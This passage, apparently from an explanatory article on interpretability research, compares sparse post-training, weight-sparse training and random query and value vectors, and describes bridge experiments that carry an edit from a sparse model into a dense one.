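| Method | Largest scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse post-training | 7 billion parameters | Two weeks on one H100 processor; slightly higher error |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of similar ability |
| Random query and value vectors | 124 million parameters | No extra learned weights; higher error with AdamW |

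All three remain research methods. The changes to attention that have reached widely used models serve other purposes. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and DeepSeek-V3.2 selects a limited number of tokens for each query to save computation. Draye and colleagues point out that such a limit suits interpretation poorly because every query gets the same number of edges, whether it needs none or many. RoPE and normalised queries and keys, which fix coordinates as a side effect, are much more common in released models than any method designed to fix them.

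Sparse post-training is the easiest of the three to apply to a model that people already use, though so far only its developers have reported results. Weight-sparse training has had more outside scrutiny, but it is prohibitively expensive. Gao and colleagues expect it never to produce frontier models. They suggest training a series of interpretable models up to GPT-3's level of ability, or sparse models that cover only a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

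They also trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate its activations into those of a four-layer dense model and back. In the sparse model, they changed a residual stream coordinate for the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. The edits show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that a bridge can match, but not that the dense model's attention heads use that information as the sparse model's do.
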